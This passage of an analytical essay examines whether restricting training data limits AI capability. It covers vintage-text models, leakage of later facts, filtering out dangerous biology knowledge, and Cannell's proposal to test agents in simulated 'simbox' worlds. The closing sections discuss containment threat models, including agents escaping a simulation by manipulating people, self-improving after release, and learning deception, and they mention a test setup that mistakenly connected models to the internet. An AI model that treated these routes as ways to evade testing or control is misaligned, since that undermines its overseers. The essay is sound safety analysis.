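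Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understands inverse functions. But the line it changed has only three plus or minus signs, so copying it and flipping one at random would work a third of the time, and the model had 100 attempts.

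In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) points out that a clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without much trouble. That person would have read nothing about programming beforehand, so a good enough learner can do without such text. The twin had the same architecture and compute as talkie, and these were enough to learn some programming from the right text. This suggests that talkie failed because it lacked the data and was poor at making up for that lack. Larger vintage models may be better at it, but the slow improvement so far suggests that this would take a great deal of compute.

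### How closely knowledge follows the text

In a test on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, Talkie's predictions get worse for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then level off. Missing data should produce this pattern, but later events also involve new words and new kinds of institution, which would make them harder to predict anyway.

Liu (2026) controlled for this in *Lüshi-1840* by training two small models of classical Chinese. Both had 294 million parameters, the same vocabulary and the same number of training steps. One learned from books selected as written before 1840. The other learned from the same books plus 34 million characters of later text, which made its training text only 2.7 per cent longer. More than half of the later text was court records. Liu then measured how many bits per character each model needed to predict two long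 histories that neither had trained on, and sorted the results by the year each passage describes.

For every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, the two models were within about 2 per cent of each other. For the 1820s, where the extra court records begin, the model without them needed 7 per cent more bits, and from the 1840s onwards it needed 10 to 20 per cent more. Liu cautions that this measures how much the training text overlaps with the sources of the histories, so some of the difference could come from repeated official phrases rather than knowledge of events.

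A test of names measures knowledge more directly. Educated people in imperial China had a second name, called a courtesy name, and Liu asked models to pick the right one for a historical person from four options. Lüshi-1840, which has just under a billion parameters, was right 82 per cent of the time for people who died before 1800, compared with 73 per cent for the modern Qwen2.5-7B, which is seven times larger. For people born in 1840 or later, Lüshi-1840 was right 35 per cent of the time and Qwen 66 per cent.

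Guessing gives 25 per cent. Lüshi-1840 could do a little better than that even for people it had never read about, because a courtesy name often relates in meaning to the person's given name. That is about as much as a learner can infer here, however much compute it has, because the rest of the choice is arbitrary and has to be learned from a written record.

### Later facts that slip through

These experiments are only as reliable as their cutoffs, and some later information has got past the cutoff in every documented vintage model. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with software designed to spot anachronisms, but when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model still correctly names Franklin Roosevelt and lists New Deal legislation. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

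Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, which may date a volume of a periodical by the year the periodical began. The model probably learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

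Liu had a harder problem because the open collections of old Chinese books carry no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model ranked the first character of the following reign name, which came into use in 1851, as the most likely next character.

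Liu then had Claude re-date about 9,600 books and wrote rules to delete passages containing names that revealed a later date. After retraining, the same character fell from first place to 203rd. But a search for clues the rules hadn't used still found later material, including at least four whole books that may date from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Questioning a model is a poor way to find such leaks, because a model can fail to recall events that its training text covers. Luo and colleagues asked vintage models about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate detail that wasn't in the question. TypewriterLM got 0.1 per cent of the events after its cutoff right, but it also got only 6.2 per cent of the earlier events right, although its text presumably covers most of them. If it recalls leaked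 events at the same rate, its text would cover about 1.6 per cent (0.1/6.2) of the later events. This estimate is very rough, since the 0.1 per cent is a single event. Still, a larger model trained on the same text would probably recall more of what leaked, and Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with scale.

Modern AI tools can also leak modern knowledge into training. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate software for reading scans, which is AI-based, sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages. They also used Claude to grade talkie's answers while training talkie to hold a conversation, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues avoided this by limiting training answers to words from an old source passage and common function words such as "the". As a result, their model follows instructions less reliably,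 at least in the version trained on only about a thousand examples.

### Attempts at rediscovery

Vintage models could also show whether AI can make a discovery that its training text leads up to but doesn't contain. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind. A developer would train a model on all text written up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis expects an AI system to pass within the next decade, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version in which an AI system has to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs independently.

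Michael Hla's project *Machina Mirabilis* was an early attempt at rediscovery, using GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900. Luo and colleagues found that the model got 23.9 per cent on the harder part of a school science test, which is no better than guessing, as most questions had four options. Results from a model this weak settle little. Its general weakness is enough to explain a failure to find new physics, and chance or a leading question could explain a sentence that sounds like new physics.

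Sloan also tested talkie on a discovery easier than relativity. In a master's thesis in the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits can carry out George Boole's nineteenth-century logic, an insight that underlies all digital computers. Sloan asked talkie whether circuits and Boole's logic might correspond in any way. "I think not," it replied, adding that electricity couldn't illustrate the propositions of logic. Sloan admits that this wasn't a fair test, because nobody has trained talkie to reason at length. Many educated people in 1930 would probably have given the same answer if asked once, without warning.

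Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models couldn't have discovered relativity because they lack a kind of reasoning. According to The Decoder, he accepts that a model could probably derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it couldn't have come up with them. AI models need a prediction error to learn from, and Zahavy argues that Einstein had none, because experiments had confirmed Newton's physics so precisely.

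Astronomers did know of one error in Newton's theory. They had found in 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicts, by 43 seconds of arc a century according to later measurements. But an unseen planet or a cloud of dust near the Sun could have explained this, so Zahavy is right that the data alone didn't point to curved spacetime.

A model with a 1911 cutoff would have less left to discover to reach general relativity than Zahavy's argument suggests. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, which became a central assumption of general relativity. Mathematicians had also developed the geometry the theory needed. A complete library from 1911 would therefore give a model much of what Einstein had, but most of these works were in German, French or Italian, and talkie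 learned almost entirely from English.

### What a failure would mean

A vintage model could fail Hassabis's test because it lacks data, compute or the right prior. Researchers can't identify the cause from a single failure, but they could with more experiments. For example, they could give the modern twin a derivation of similar difficulty in a field it has read about. If the twin also fails, they can't infer anything about the effect of the missing text from the vintage model's failure. The twin would probably fail at talkie's scale, since talkie's training used about one 25,000th of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

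If the twin succeeds, the researcher could add Einstein's assumptions to the vintage model's prompt. If the model then completed the theory, it would have the necessary mathematics and reasoning but lack the ability to find the right starting point. This would support Zahavy's view, but it would not show that the model was worse than people at discovery, because thousands of physicists could read the same journals in 1911 and only one arrived at the theory.

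A model's success at deriving relativity would be harder to interpret if text from after the cutoff had slipped into its training data. One popular account of the theory in a misdated magazine could reveal the answer, and a search for Einstein's later terms might not find it. Testing a model on several unrelated discoveries would help, since the same leak is unlikely to reveal them all.

No vintage model large enough for such tests seems to exist yet. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but Liu's October review of the field mentions nothing larger than the April version of talkie. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT.

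At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters and take 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on, about the same as GPT-3. Training on the text four times could justify perhaps 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The supply of old text will therefore limit these models long before the supply of chips does. The most promising way around this is reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic problems with checkable answers, which could improve a vintage model's reasoning without giving it any information about the twentieth century.

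### Removing one subject

A vintage model's training data lacks all text written after its cutoff, so it is hard to tell which missing text causes which failure. Removing a single subject from modern training data makes the cause easier to identify. Developers also have a practical reason to do this, since a model that never learned how to make a weapon can't be tricked into explaining it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed from the training data text about biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, close to talkie's total. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a long list, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training text and 9 per cent of the text for the final stage. The filtered models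 went through the remaining text slightly more than once to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

The usual multiple-choice test for this subject was a weak measure of what the models had lost, because a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent right and the unfiltered model got only about 50. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also measured the probability each model assigned to each answer without being shown the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

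In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. An article about growing vegetables in water may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a document filter must keep that sentence or lose the whole article. Short passages can matter. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford used a small classifier to mark each medical token. The training program then ignores the network's errors on marked tokens and, in one version, also replaces those tokens with a blank placeholder.

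The largest models with medical content filtered out of their training data, at 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, which overlaps with medicine, but no worse in other sciences or the humanities. On open-ended health questions, Claude was 10 to 20 times less likely to judge their answers correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

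The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of medical tokens it finds with the share of its marks that are right, was 0.89 on web text, so it probably missed around a tenth of the medical tokens. At this scale, the missed tokens weren't enough to teach the models medicine. A larger model might learn more from them, as TypewriterLM's successors may from misdated journals.

### Whether more compute closes the gap

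Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect of filtering changes with scale. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the compute to match a model trained with document filtering, and 1/7,000 to match one trained with token filtering. The reduction in compute was smaller for smaller models, so filtering became more effective with scale.

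This happens because the filtered models improve more slowly as compute increases, so the gap widens, as it did between the LSTM and the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If the exponent on compute were half as large for filtered models as for unfiltered ones, training with 100 times as much compute would make the factor 10 times larger. The filtered models still get better at medical text, because general English helps with any text.

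The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to train. A 7,000th of that would train a network of only about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest in the study, so the figure seems to come from extending a line beyond the data. Loss is also biased in favour of token filtering, because that method never trains the network to predict medical words. Exam scores are fairer evidence, but Rathi and Radford could use them only for the largest models, because the smaller ones scored no better than chance even without filtering. The finding that filtering gets more effective with scale is therefore based only on loss.

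Both studies also used little compute by current standards. A leading model reasons much better than these networks and might work out some medicine from the chemistry and biology left in its training text, but it couldn't infer the results of drug trials.

### Supplying the missing knowledge later

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it. They had Claude write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model that can search the web could fetch such passages itself, so filtering does little to restrict access to information that is easy to find.

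Claude wrote the questions so that the passage would contain the answer, so this mainly tests reading, which both filtered and vintage models can do. It doesn't show that a prompt can replace years of study. The Python experiment comes closer to testing that, because the examples in the prompt gave talkie correct code to learn from. Talkie still managed only small changes. So in models of this size, a prompt restores individual facts much more easily than it teaches a skill.

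Further training can teach a model more than a prompt can, but it takes a fair amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the withheld material, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. This is good evidence that filtering keeps the knowledge out instead of hiding it. But the retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so somebody with more of the right documents could train the models much further.

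Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining, relative to their original compute, to match an unfiltered model on medical text. The filtered models could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as unfiltered ones could, though they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They had apparently learned to recognise the subject as unfamiliar. An agent that can recognise an unfamiliar subject, and can ask questions or look things up, has a way to find out what it is missing.

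Nobody has published a filtering experiment near the scale of today's leading models. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that these models learn far more from a prompt than talkie does. A million-token prompt holds about 770,000 words, enough for several textbooks. A leading model that had never read any medicine could probably learn a useful amount from medical textbooks in its prompt, but it would lack the thousands of worked cases and repeated explanations that an ordinary model sees in training.

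## How capable an agent raised in a restricted simulated world would be

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell suggests raising AI agents in simulated worlds with roughly the technology of antiquity and no information about our world. He calls such a world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. Agents would start life there, learn a language, grow up among other agents and usually die there.

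Developers would use the simulated world to compare agents with different architectures and learning rules, see which ones became both intelligent and altruistic, and refine the best. Only a design that had done well would get a final training run with modern knowledge. Cannell therefore thinks the method would ideally add only one training run, so a laboratory that needs N runs to find a good design would need N + 1.

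The simplest simbox could be a text adventure in which a language model describes events. A more complex one might resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be detailed fantasy worlds. Magic would replace technology, and agents would have a practical reason to work out its rules. Their progress would indicate how inventive agents of the same design might be in our world. Magic could also stand in for specific inventions, such as nuclear weapons. In one final test, an agent that has won control of its world would have to choose between keeping that power forever and giving up its own life to bring everyone else back. Panels of people would score what the agents did, and the scores would never enter the simulation, so the agents couldn't learn to please the judges.

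The test works best if the agents don't suspect they are being tested. Cannell worries more that agents will invent a religion with a last judgement than that they will hack their way out of the simulation. An agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour has a selfish reason to behave well, which makes its altruism hard to measure.

### The genius in the village

Cannell says agents in a simbox would not be especially capable or dangerous, because compute would limit them somewhat and data would limit them most. He imagines John von Neumann or Albert Einstein growing up in a village around 400 BCE. At best, he thinks, the child would become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer or a nobody. Even with the same lifetime compute as the modern scientist, the child would lack what Cannell describes as the compressed knowledge of 100 billion human lifetimes. He notes that Plato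 had a vague idea that our world is a simulation, but was still billions of lifetimes away from being able to act on it.

The example is convincing about technology, because nobody in 400 BCE could have built a transistor, however clever they were. But a genius in a village also lacks teachers, writing materials and free time, and a developer who wants to measure intelligence would probably give the simulated agent all three.

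The example is also weak evidence about power over other people, which has never depended on modern science. Sophists were teaching persuasion for money in Athens by 400 BCE, and Alexander the Great conquered the Persian Empire before he was 30. Cannell partly accepts this, saying in a footnote that a well-designed simulation might leave a hypothetical superintelligence no escape route except manipulating people.

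### One lifetime of data

Chinchilla's formula gives a rough idea of how much a present-day network could learn from one lifetime of language. A billion tokens is a reasonable round figure for a lifetime, between the usual 200 million words and Cannell's 3 billion. If the network has unlimited parameters, only the data term and the floor remain:

L = 1.69 + 410.7/(10^9)^0.28 ≈ 2.93

With a trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.87. The re-fitted constants give 2.88 instead of 2.93 and 1.90 instead of 1.87, so the gap is about the same. At a loss of 2.93, the network typically gives the correct token a probability of 5.3 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent at 1.87. With the original constants, the formula predicts that a network with only 260 million parameters, a sixth as many as the largest GPT-2 from 2019, would reach 2.93 after training on about 8.5 billion tokens.

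Repeating the data and averaging several networks would help. If these methods helped as much as having 13 times the data, as they did in the best of the small experiments, the loss could fall to about 2.3, which is still far above 1.87.

The exact figures don't carry over, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to ordinary modern text, while an agent in a simbox would hear simpler language and also see, move and handle things. But the BabyLM models, which learned from a tenth as many words, were also weak at almost everything except grammar. With present methods, an agent with only one lifetime of experience would probably be feeble.

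Such an agent would be safe, but testing it would be almost pointless. If it can barely follow a conversation, its choice between power and self-sacrifice wouldn't show what a more capable agent would do. The proposal therefore depends on a learner that gets about as much from a billion words as a person does. Cannell expects such a learner because he thinks human-level AI will come from reverse-engineering the brain.

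Chinchilla's constants wouldn't apply to an agent that learned from data as efficiently as a human does. A lifetime in the simbox could make such an agent as capable as a clever adult of that world, and the same design would presumably learn far more from the internet than today's networks do. So the simbox only becomes a useful test once developers have largely overcome the data inefficiency that makes today's networks safe to test.

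### Pooling the experience of a thousand copies

An agent in a simbox might also learn from many lives at once. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would need about 10 terabytes to store its connections, almost a thousand times the memory of one high-end chip in 2022. He expects 1,000 chips to run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time, but to fit in memory, the agents would have to share most of their skills, concepts and memories. He calls these near-copies mindclones.

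He suggests placing 100 copies of an agent in 100 separate worlds and retraining each copy on all the copies' experiences while it sleeps. Each would then seem to learn almost 100 times faster than its own life could explain, and some of the shared memories might appear as dreams.

If 1,000 copies each lived through a billion different tokens, together they would have a trillion, and the lowest possible loss would fall from 2.93 to 1.87. But their lives would overlap, since they would learn the same language, hear similar stories and do similar work. Suppose a fraction s of each copy's experience is the same for all of them and the rest is unique. The number of different tokens is then:

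U = 10^9 × (s + 1,000 × (1 − s))

| Share of experience common to all copies | Different tokens | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 trillion | 1.87 |
| 90% | 101 billion | 2.03 |
| 99% | 11 billion | 2.32 |
| 99.9% | 2 billion | 2.71 |
| 100% | 1 billion | 2.93 |

Even at 90 per cent overlap, pooling removes most of the disadvantage. The table underestimates the agents' learning a little because it gives repeated experience no value, when a few repeats are worth nearly as much as new text. It also overestimates their learning in another way, because experiences can differ without teaching anything new. A thousand harvests in a thousand villages teach much the same farming. Copies of one mind will also tend to make the same choices, and Cannell warns that too much sharing produces a "hivemind" that explores too little. Developers can reduce the overlap by making the worlds more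 varied, which he recommends anyway for better tests, but this also weakens the limit that keeps the agents ignorant.

Time and money also limit pooling. In a year of real time, 1,000 agents gather 1,000 years of experience, or about 33 lifetimes of 30 years. Cannell expected to use copies mainly to save time, and at his figures 100 of them could gather 20 years of experience in ten or eleven weeks. The whole pool would then contain a single lifetime of experience, so his argument about data would still hold. A thousand full lifetimes would take 30,000 agent-years, or 30,000 to 300,000 chip-years at his ratio of one to ten chips per agent. For comparison, training Grok 4 took about 28,000 chip-years on newer chips. Only the largest developers could afford to run a thousand lifetimes.

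If the learner is as efficient as a person, pooling would give the village example one mind with a thousand lifetimes of experience, and no need to write anything down, instead of one genius with a single lifetime. The historian Reviel Netz has estimated that all of Greek antiquity produced perhaps a thousand mathematicians at most, including Euclid and Archimedes. A thousand near-copies would be less varied than those people, but they could spend all their time on mathematics. They would still have only a hundred-millionth of the lifetimes behind modern knowledge, so it seems plausible that they would rediscover Greek geometry, but not modern physics.

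### Where the agents' culture comes from

A reader of Cannell's essay worried that simboxes would take too many resources. The reader argued that today's models train quickly because people have already written the internet, and that reaching similar intelligence without it would take an effort closer to simulating a civilisation than a single agent. Cannell replied that human brains have hardly changed in a few thousand years, so a childhood in an ancient world should work as well as a modern one and take the same resources. Designers can also give a fantasy world its own history and books. They only need to keep out modern knowledge and anything else that would be out of place.

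This would lower the cost, but every book designers supply adds to the agents' data, so the limit on capability depends on how much the designers write and how well they check it. If a language model narrates the world, the agents learn from a system trained on internet text. Its descriptions could pass on modern ideas about disease, money or probability without using any modern words. The vintage models, whose makers tried hard to keep later facts out, suggest that some of these ideas would get through. In *Blog post review* (2022), an assessment of Cannell's essay, the blogger Peter McCluskey asks how much fiction security-minded people would have to write to create many rich worlds safely.

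### What agents have learned in simulated worlds

Researchers have trained agents in simulated worlds without using recordings of people. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a set of small 3D worlds built at DeepMind. A program generates the landscape, the objects and the goals. Each goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent sees the world in first person and earns reward for every moment its goal is met. The program changes the tasks as the agent improves, and each new generation of agents begins by learning from the last.

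After playing about 700,000 different games, the final agents could earn some reward on every test level that people can solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had never played. When an agent didn't know how to reach its goal, it often tried things until something worked. This shows that general habits of problem-solving can develop without human examples, although engineers designed the physics, the goals and the rewards.

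Earning some reward is a weak test, though, because an agent can do it by meeting its goal for a moment in a two-minute game. The agents also learned slowly by human standards. Stooke and colleagues report large gains on new tasks after another 100 million steps of practice, which took about half an hour of computing but amounts to about 150 days of continuous play.

Minecraft allows a closer comparison because researchers have trained agents for it with and without human recordings. OpenAI's VPT (2022) first learned to imitate human players from about 70,000 hours of online video. It then improved through reinforcement learning until it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games. An agent that began reinforcement learning from a random network, without the videos, earned almost no reward.

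In 2023, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent, DreamerV3, to find diamonds in Minecraft without videos of people playing. The agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and practises in the situations it predicts. It found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. But the researchers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, so it still relied on human knowledge of what a good player does first. They also replaced the crafting menus with single commands and made blocks break faster.

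Dreamer 4 (2025) learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. It used the recordings to build its own simulation of the game, practised in that simulation, and then found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of hour-long games. It needed far less human data than VPT, but all its information about the game still came from people's recordings.

More recent agents can do a wider range of things but depend much more on data from people. According to t3n's *Neuer KI-Agent von Deepmind setzt auf Gemini und lernt in virtuellen Videospiel-Welten*, DeepMind built SIMA 2 (2025) on its language model Gemini and trained it on recordings of people playing eight commercial games and exploring three worlds of DeepMind's own. The agent could follow instructions in unfamiliar worlds generated by another DeepMind system, Genie 3. Gemini also set the agent new tasks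 and gave it tips when it failed, and the agent often succeeded after several attempts. This stage used no new recordings, but both Gemini and the agent had already learned from the internet.

Generated worlds contain human data too. Sci-Tech Today's *Waymo Taps DeepMind's Genie 3 to Build 'Waymo World Model'* says that Genie 3 learned about the world from a vast collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to create streets with rare hazards, and trains its driving software on both these and real journeys, according to The News International's *Waymo trains robotaxis in virtual cities using DeepMind's Genie 3*. Genie 4, released to testers in October 2026, uses the Gemini Omni model to match how the real world looks and behaves, according to news.at's *Genie 4*. An agent raised in such a world would see modern objects and people unless its makers removed them.

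These worlds are also short-lived. DeepMind says that worlds like Genie 4's could train agents such as SIMA, but a scene stays consistent for at most two minutes, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. A 30-year upbringing is about eight million times longer. Ordinary game engines avoid this problem by storing where everything is, so an early simbox would more likely resemble Minecraft. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* adds that agents trained on inaccurate physics may learn to solve problems that don't exist outside the simulation. This is a serious concern for training robots but matters less for Cannell's proposal, because he thinks a simbox can have almost any physics as long as it gives agents interesting things to learn.

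So far, agents trained without human recordings have mastered narrow worlds, while agents that cope with varied worlds have learned mostly from people. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* (2026) describes general-purpose agents for open 3D worlds as largely unexplored and attributes this mainly to the lack of large annotated datasets. Nobody has raised an agent from scratch to anything like general intelligence, so Cannell's expectation remains untested.

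### What a weak result would mean

Cannell's argument gives reason to think an agent would be fairly harmless while it stays in the simbox. It gives much less reason to think the same design would be harmless with internet access, because an agent can lack knowledge and still reason very well.

If a simulated world has a magic system, the rules of magic are part of the simulation. An agent can therefore discover all of them by experiment, much as AlphaZero learned to play chess well by playing against itself. For learning these rules, compute can replace human data almost completely. With enough practice, the agent could become better than any person at designing experiments, tracing causes and planning, without learning any facts about our world. It would lack those facts when it left the simbox, but a prompt can supply missing facts much more easily than missing skills.

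A test result is therefore closer to a lower bound on the design's capability. It may also rank designs incorrectly. A comparison using a small set of training images would have ranked the first Vision Transformers below convolutional networks, but they did better than those networks when trained on more data. A design could likewise look harmless in a simbox because it had too little data to learn from.

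McCluskey considers a more extreme version, in which the simbox prevents an AI from rapidly improving itself and the AI does so once outside. He puts the chance of this below 1 per cent, but says the question deserves more thought. His estimate seems too low given how Cannell would build the worlds. Cannell says in a reply to the review that minds in a simbox would not be made of matter and that its physics would not support computers. An agent there couldn't build a better machine to think with or rewrite its own program, but outside it might do both. The chance could be below 1 per cent only if rapid self-improvement is very unlikely anywhere. Cannell thinks it is, because he believes brains are already close to the physical limits of efficiency, but no simbox could test that belief.

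He has suggested that developers could imitate self-improvement by upgrading an agent when it drinks a magic potion. This would show how the agent behaves after becoming cleverer, but not how good it is at making itself cleverer, since the developers would have to invent the improvement.

### Whether good behaviour would carry over

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes calls simbox testing an excellent idea and wants people to start building the software for it, but he would treat it as an extra layer of protection. He argues that the same training procedure might produce a well-meaning agent in the simbox and a dangerous one in reality, because the two environments differ in many ways. Keeping agents ignorant of computers helps contain them, but it also makes the simbox less like the world where they will eventually work.

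How serious this is depends on how developers use the results. If they have good theoretical reasons to expect a design to be altruistic, they can work out how it might fail and build worlds that test for those failures. If they just adjust designs until one passes, they won't know which differences matter. Cannell replied that developers would mostly have to settle for adjusting designs, since trial and error has driven most progress in deep learning. Byrnes thought Cannell was underselling his own plan, which includes fairly specific ideas about how altruism develops and could go wrong.

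Cannell responded to the difference between worlds by arguing that people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 are about equally well aligned, so a sound design should survive a similar change. He added that a simbox could include analogues of technological concepts where necessary. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that moves from an ancient village to a modern city. But an agent leaving a simbox would also learn that people had invented its world and that it is a program that can be copied or edited, and no human generation has had to absorb anything like that. Byrnes considers the discovery of computation especially dangerous, hard to reason about and risky to rehearse inside a simbox.

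The comparison also shows that a test of character is a poor measure of capability. A person born in 2000 has much the same brain as one born in the year 0, but lives in a society that can build nuclear weapons. Even if the agent's values stayed the same after it left the simulated world, any flaw in them could do far more damage.

### Realism and containment

A richer world tests agents better but also gives them more to learn. To show whether an agent would abuse power, the world has to offer it power, rivals to outwit and allies to win over. An agent that reaches Cannell's final choice has had years of practice at gaining control of a world. Cannell points out that taking control isn't in itself a sign of bad intentions, since a benevolent agent might do it to stop a worse one. The skills would be useful whatever the agent's intentions, and deceiving or persuading others requires much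 less knowledge of our world than making a weapon does.

McCluskey regards this trade-off as one of the main problems. He suggests that a small village might be enough to show whether an agent is a psychopath, but not how it treats outsiders. An agent in a small, poor world might also be less ambitious than it would be in ours. In a world with vast resources, it might try to build planet-sized computers and discover the simulation when they failed. Cannell answers this last worry by pointing to the simulated world's physics, which would rule out computers. He also says that training on chips with little memory naturally produces many agents at once, and that simpler computer-controlled characters can make up the rest of the population, as in games. McCluskey remained sceptical about how little compute this would need.

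A commenter on the copy of *Blog post review* on McCluskey's own site objected that the test would be worthless unless the other characters were also intelligent and humanlike, and doubted that anyone could make such characters without scanning human brains. This looks like much less of an obstacle in 2026, when language models can convincingly play a shopkeeper or rival. But they learned to do so from human text, so relying on them would expose the agent to the outside knowledge that a simbox is supposed to keep out.

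McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could keep agents inside the simulated world if this were their top priority, but moderately worried about what happens when they trade it off against other goals. Simple mistakes can also break the isolation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a setup error had connected Claude models to the internet during tests that the models had been told were simulated.

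Cannell thinks the most likely outcome is failure, either because simboxes cost too much to compete with other ways of training AI or because developers release agents after too little testing. Events since 2022 fit the first worry, as the leading systems learned from the internet from the start. He warned that there would be trouble if agents with full web access reached human level before agents trained in games.

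A developer who built a simbox could learn more from it by varying how much experience the agents get. Raising agents of the same design on one, ten and a hundred lifetimes of varied data would show how steeply their abilities rise with experience. A steep rise would be a warning even if the agent with one lifetime of data were harmless. Forecasts for agents trained on as much data as leading models would still be uncertain, because a hundred lifetimes is about 100 billion tokens and those models train on hundreds of times more.
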